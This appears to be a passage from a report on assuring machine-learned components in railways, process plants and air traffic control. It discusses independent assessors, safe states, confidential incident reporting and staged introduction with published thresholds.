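Railways use independent assessors for signalling, and petrochemical plants have a more limited version of the practice. IEC 61511 requires a competent senior person from outside the project's design team to help assess the shutdown system. A learned controller usually sits in the basic process control system, which has no safety integrity level, so the standard doesn't require that person to examine it. Companies could correct this cheaply by asking the same assessor to review what the controller can do to the plant and how often it is likely to trigger the shutdown system.

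Independent assessment fails if the assessor cannot understand the evidence, depends on the company for future work, or lacks the power to delay the project. For learned components, the most likely problem is a lack of expertise, because few people understand both signalling and neural networks, and many of those who do work for the suppliers. An assessor from another sector could examine the data and training methods, but would need a railway engineer to judge whether the test scenarios are realistic.

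Defined safe states are harder to transfer between industries. On a railway, the safe state is a stopped train, and an assessor can check that every detected fault leads to it. A petrochemical plant can often define its safe state as a list of valve positions, which allows the same check, except where a reaction could run away during the shutdown.

An air traffic sector has a temporary safe state if its existing clearances would keep aircraft apart, without new ones, for longer than a controller needs to take over. Suppose the clearances in force are good for two minutes and a controller who has only been watching needs five minutes to understand the traffic. The safe state would then end three minutes too early. The provider could allow fewer aircraft into the sector, issue longer-lasting clearances or keep the controller more involved. The railway practice of relying on a safe state fails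 where none of these is possible, for example around a busy airport where arriving aircraft need a new instruction every minute or so.

### Incident reporting and staged introduction outside air traffic control

Confidential reporting worked in aviation once NASA ran it separately from the regulator and reporters had immunity. Plants and railways could use the same arrangement for machine-learned components. The reports would help developers, because staff often notice odd behaviour long before it causes harm. Reporting fails when staff expect punishment, as they did under the FAA's first scheme, or when they mistake an error for normal operation, as the drivers near Fort Totten did.

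Driverless operation also makes it easier for a failure to go unreported. A GoA4 train has no driver to alert the signaller, as one did on the Cambrian line, and its passengers do not know the speed limit. The operator would have to replace the driver's reports with automatic checks, such as comparing the train's speed with a separately stored list of restrictions, and employ someone to investigate any differences. A plant that covers more units with fewer operators similarly has fewer people to notice and report faults.

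Air traffic authorities also introduce some changes in stages. They reduced the vertical spacing between aircraft to 1,000 feet over the North Atlantic in 1997, Europe in 2002 and the United States in 2005, and measured how accurately aircraft held their heights. The early stages provided evidence for the later ones because altimeter errors occur over both ocean and land, and because analysts could measure small errors without waiting for a collision.

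A railway or plant can copy this staged approach if each stage exposes the component to the hazard that matters later. Running the new signalling system in the background at Joo Koon did not do that. A stage can also be too short. If a dangerous fault appears once in 10,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour trial has a 90 per cent chance of ending before the fault appears. Running the trial for 1,000 hours on each of ten trains reduces that chance to 37 per cent, as long as the trains meet different conditions.

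Staging fails as a safeguard if the company decides what counts as success after seeing the results. The FAA took this risk when it expanded SMART nationally before finishing the validation. A railway or refinery that introduces a component in stages should publish its thresholds beforehand, including how many missed obstacles or manual takeovers would send the component back to the previous stage. It should also decide in advance whether a retrained version has to start again from the first stage.
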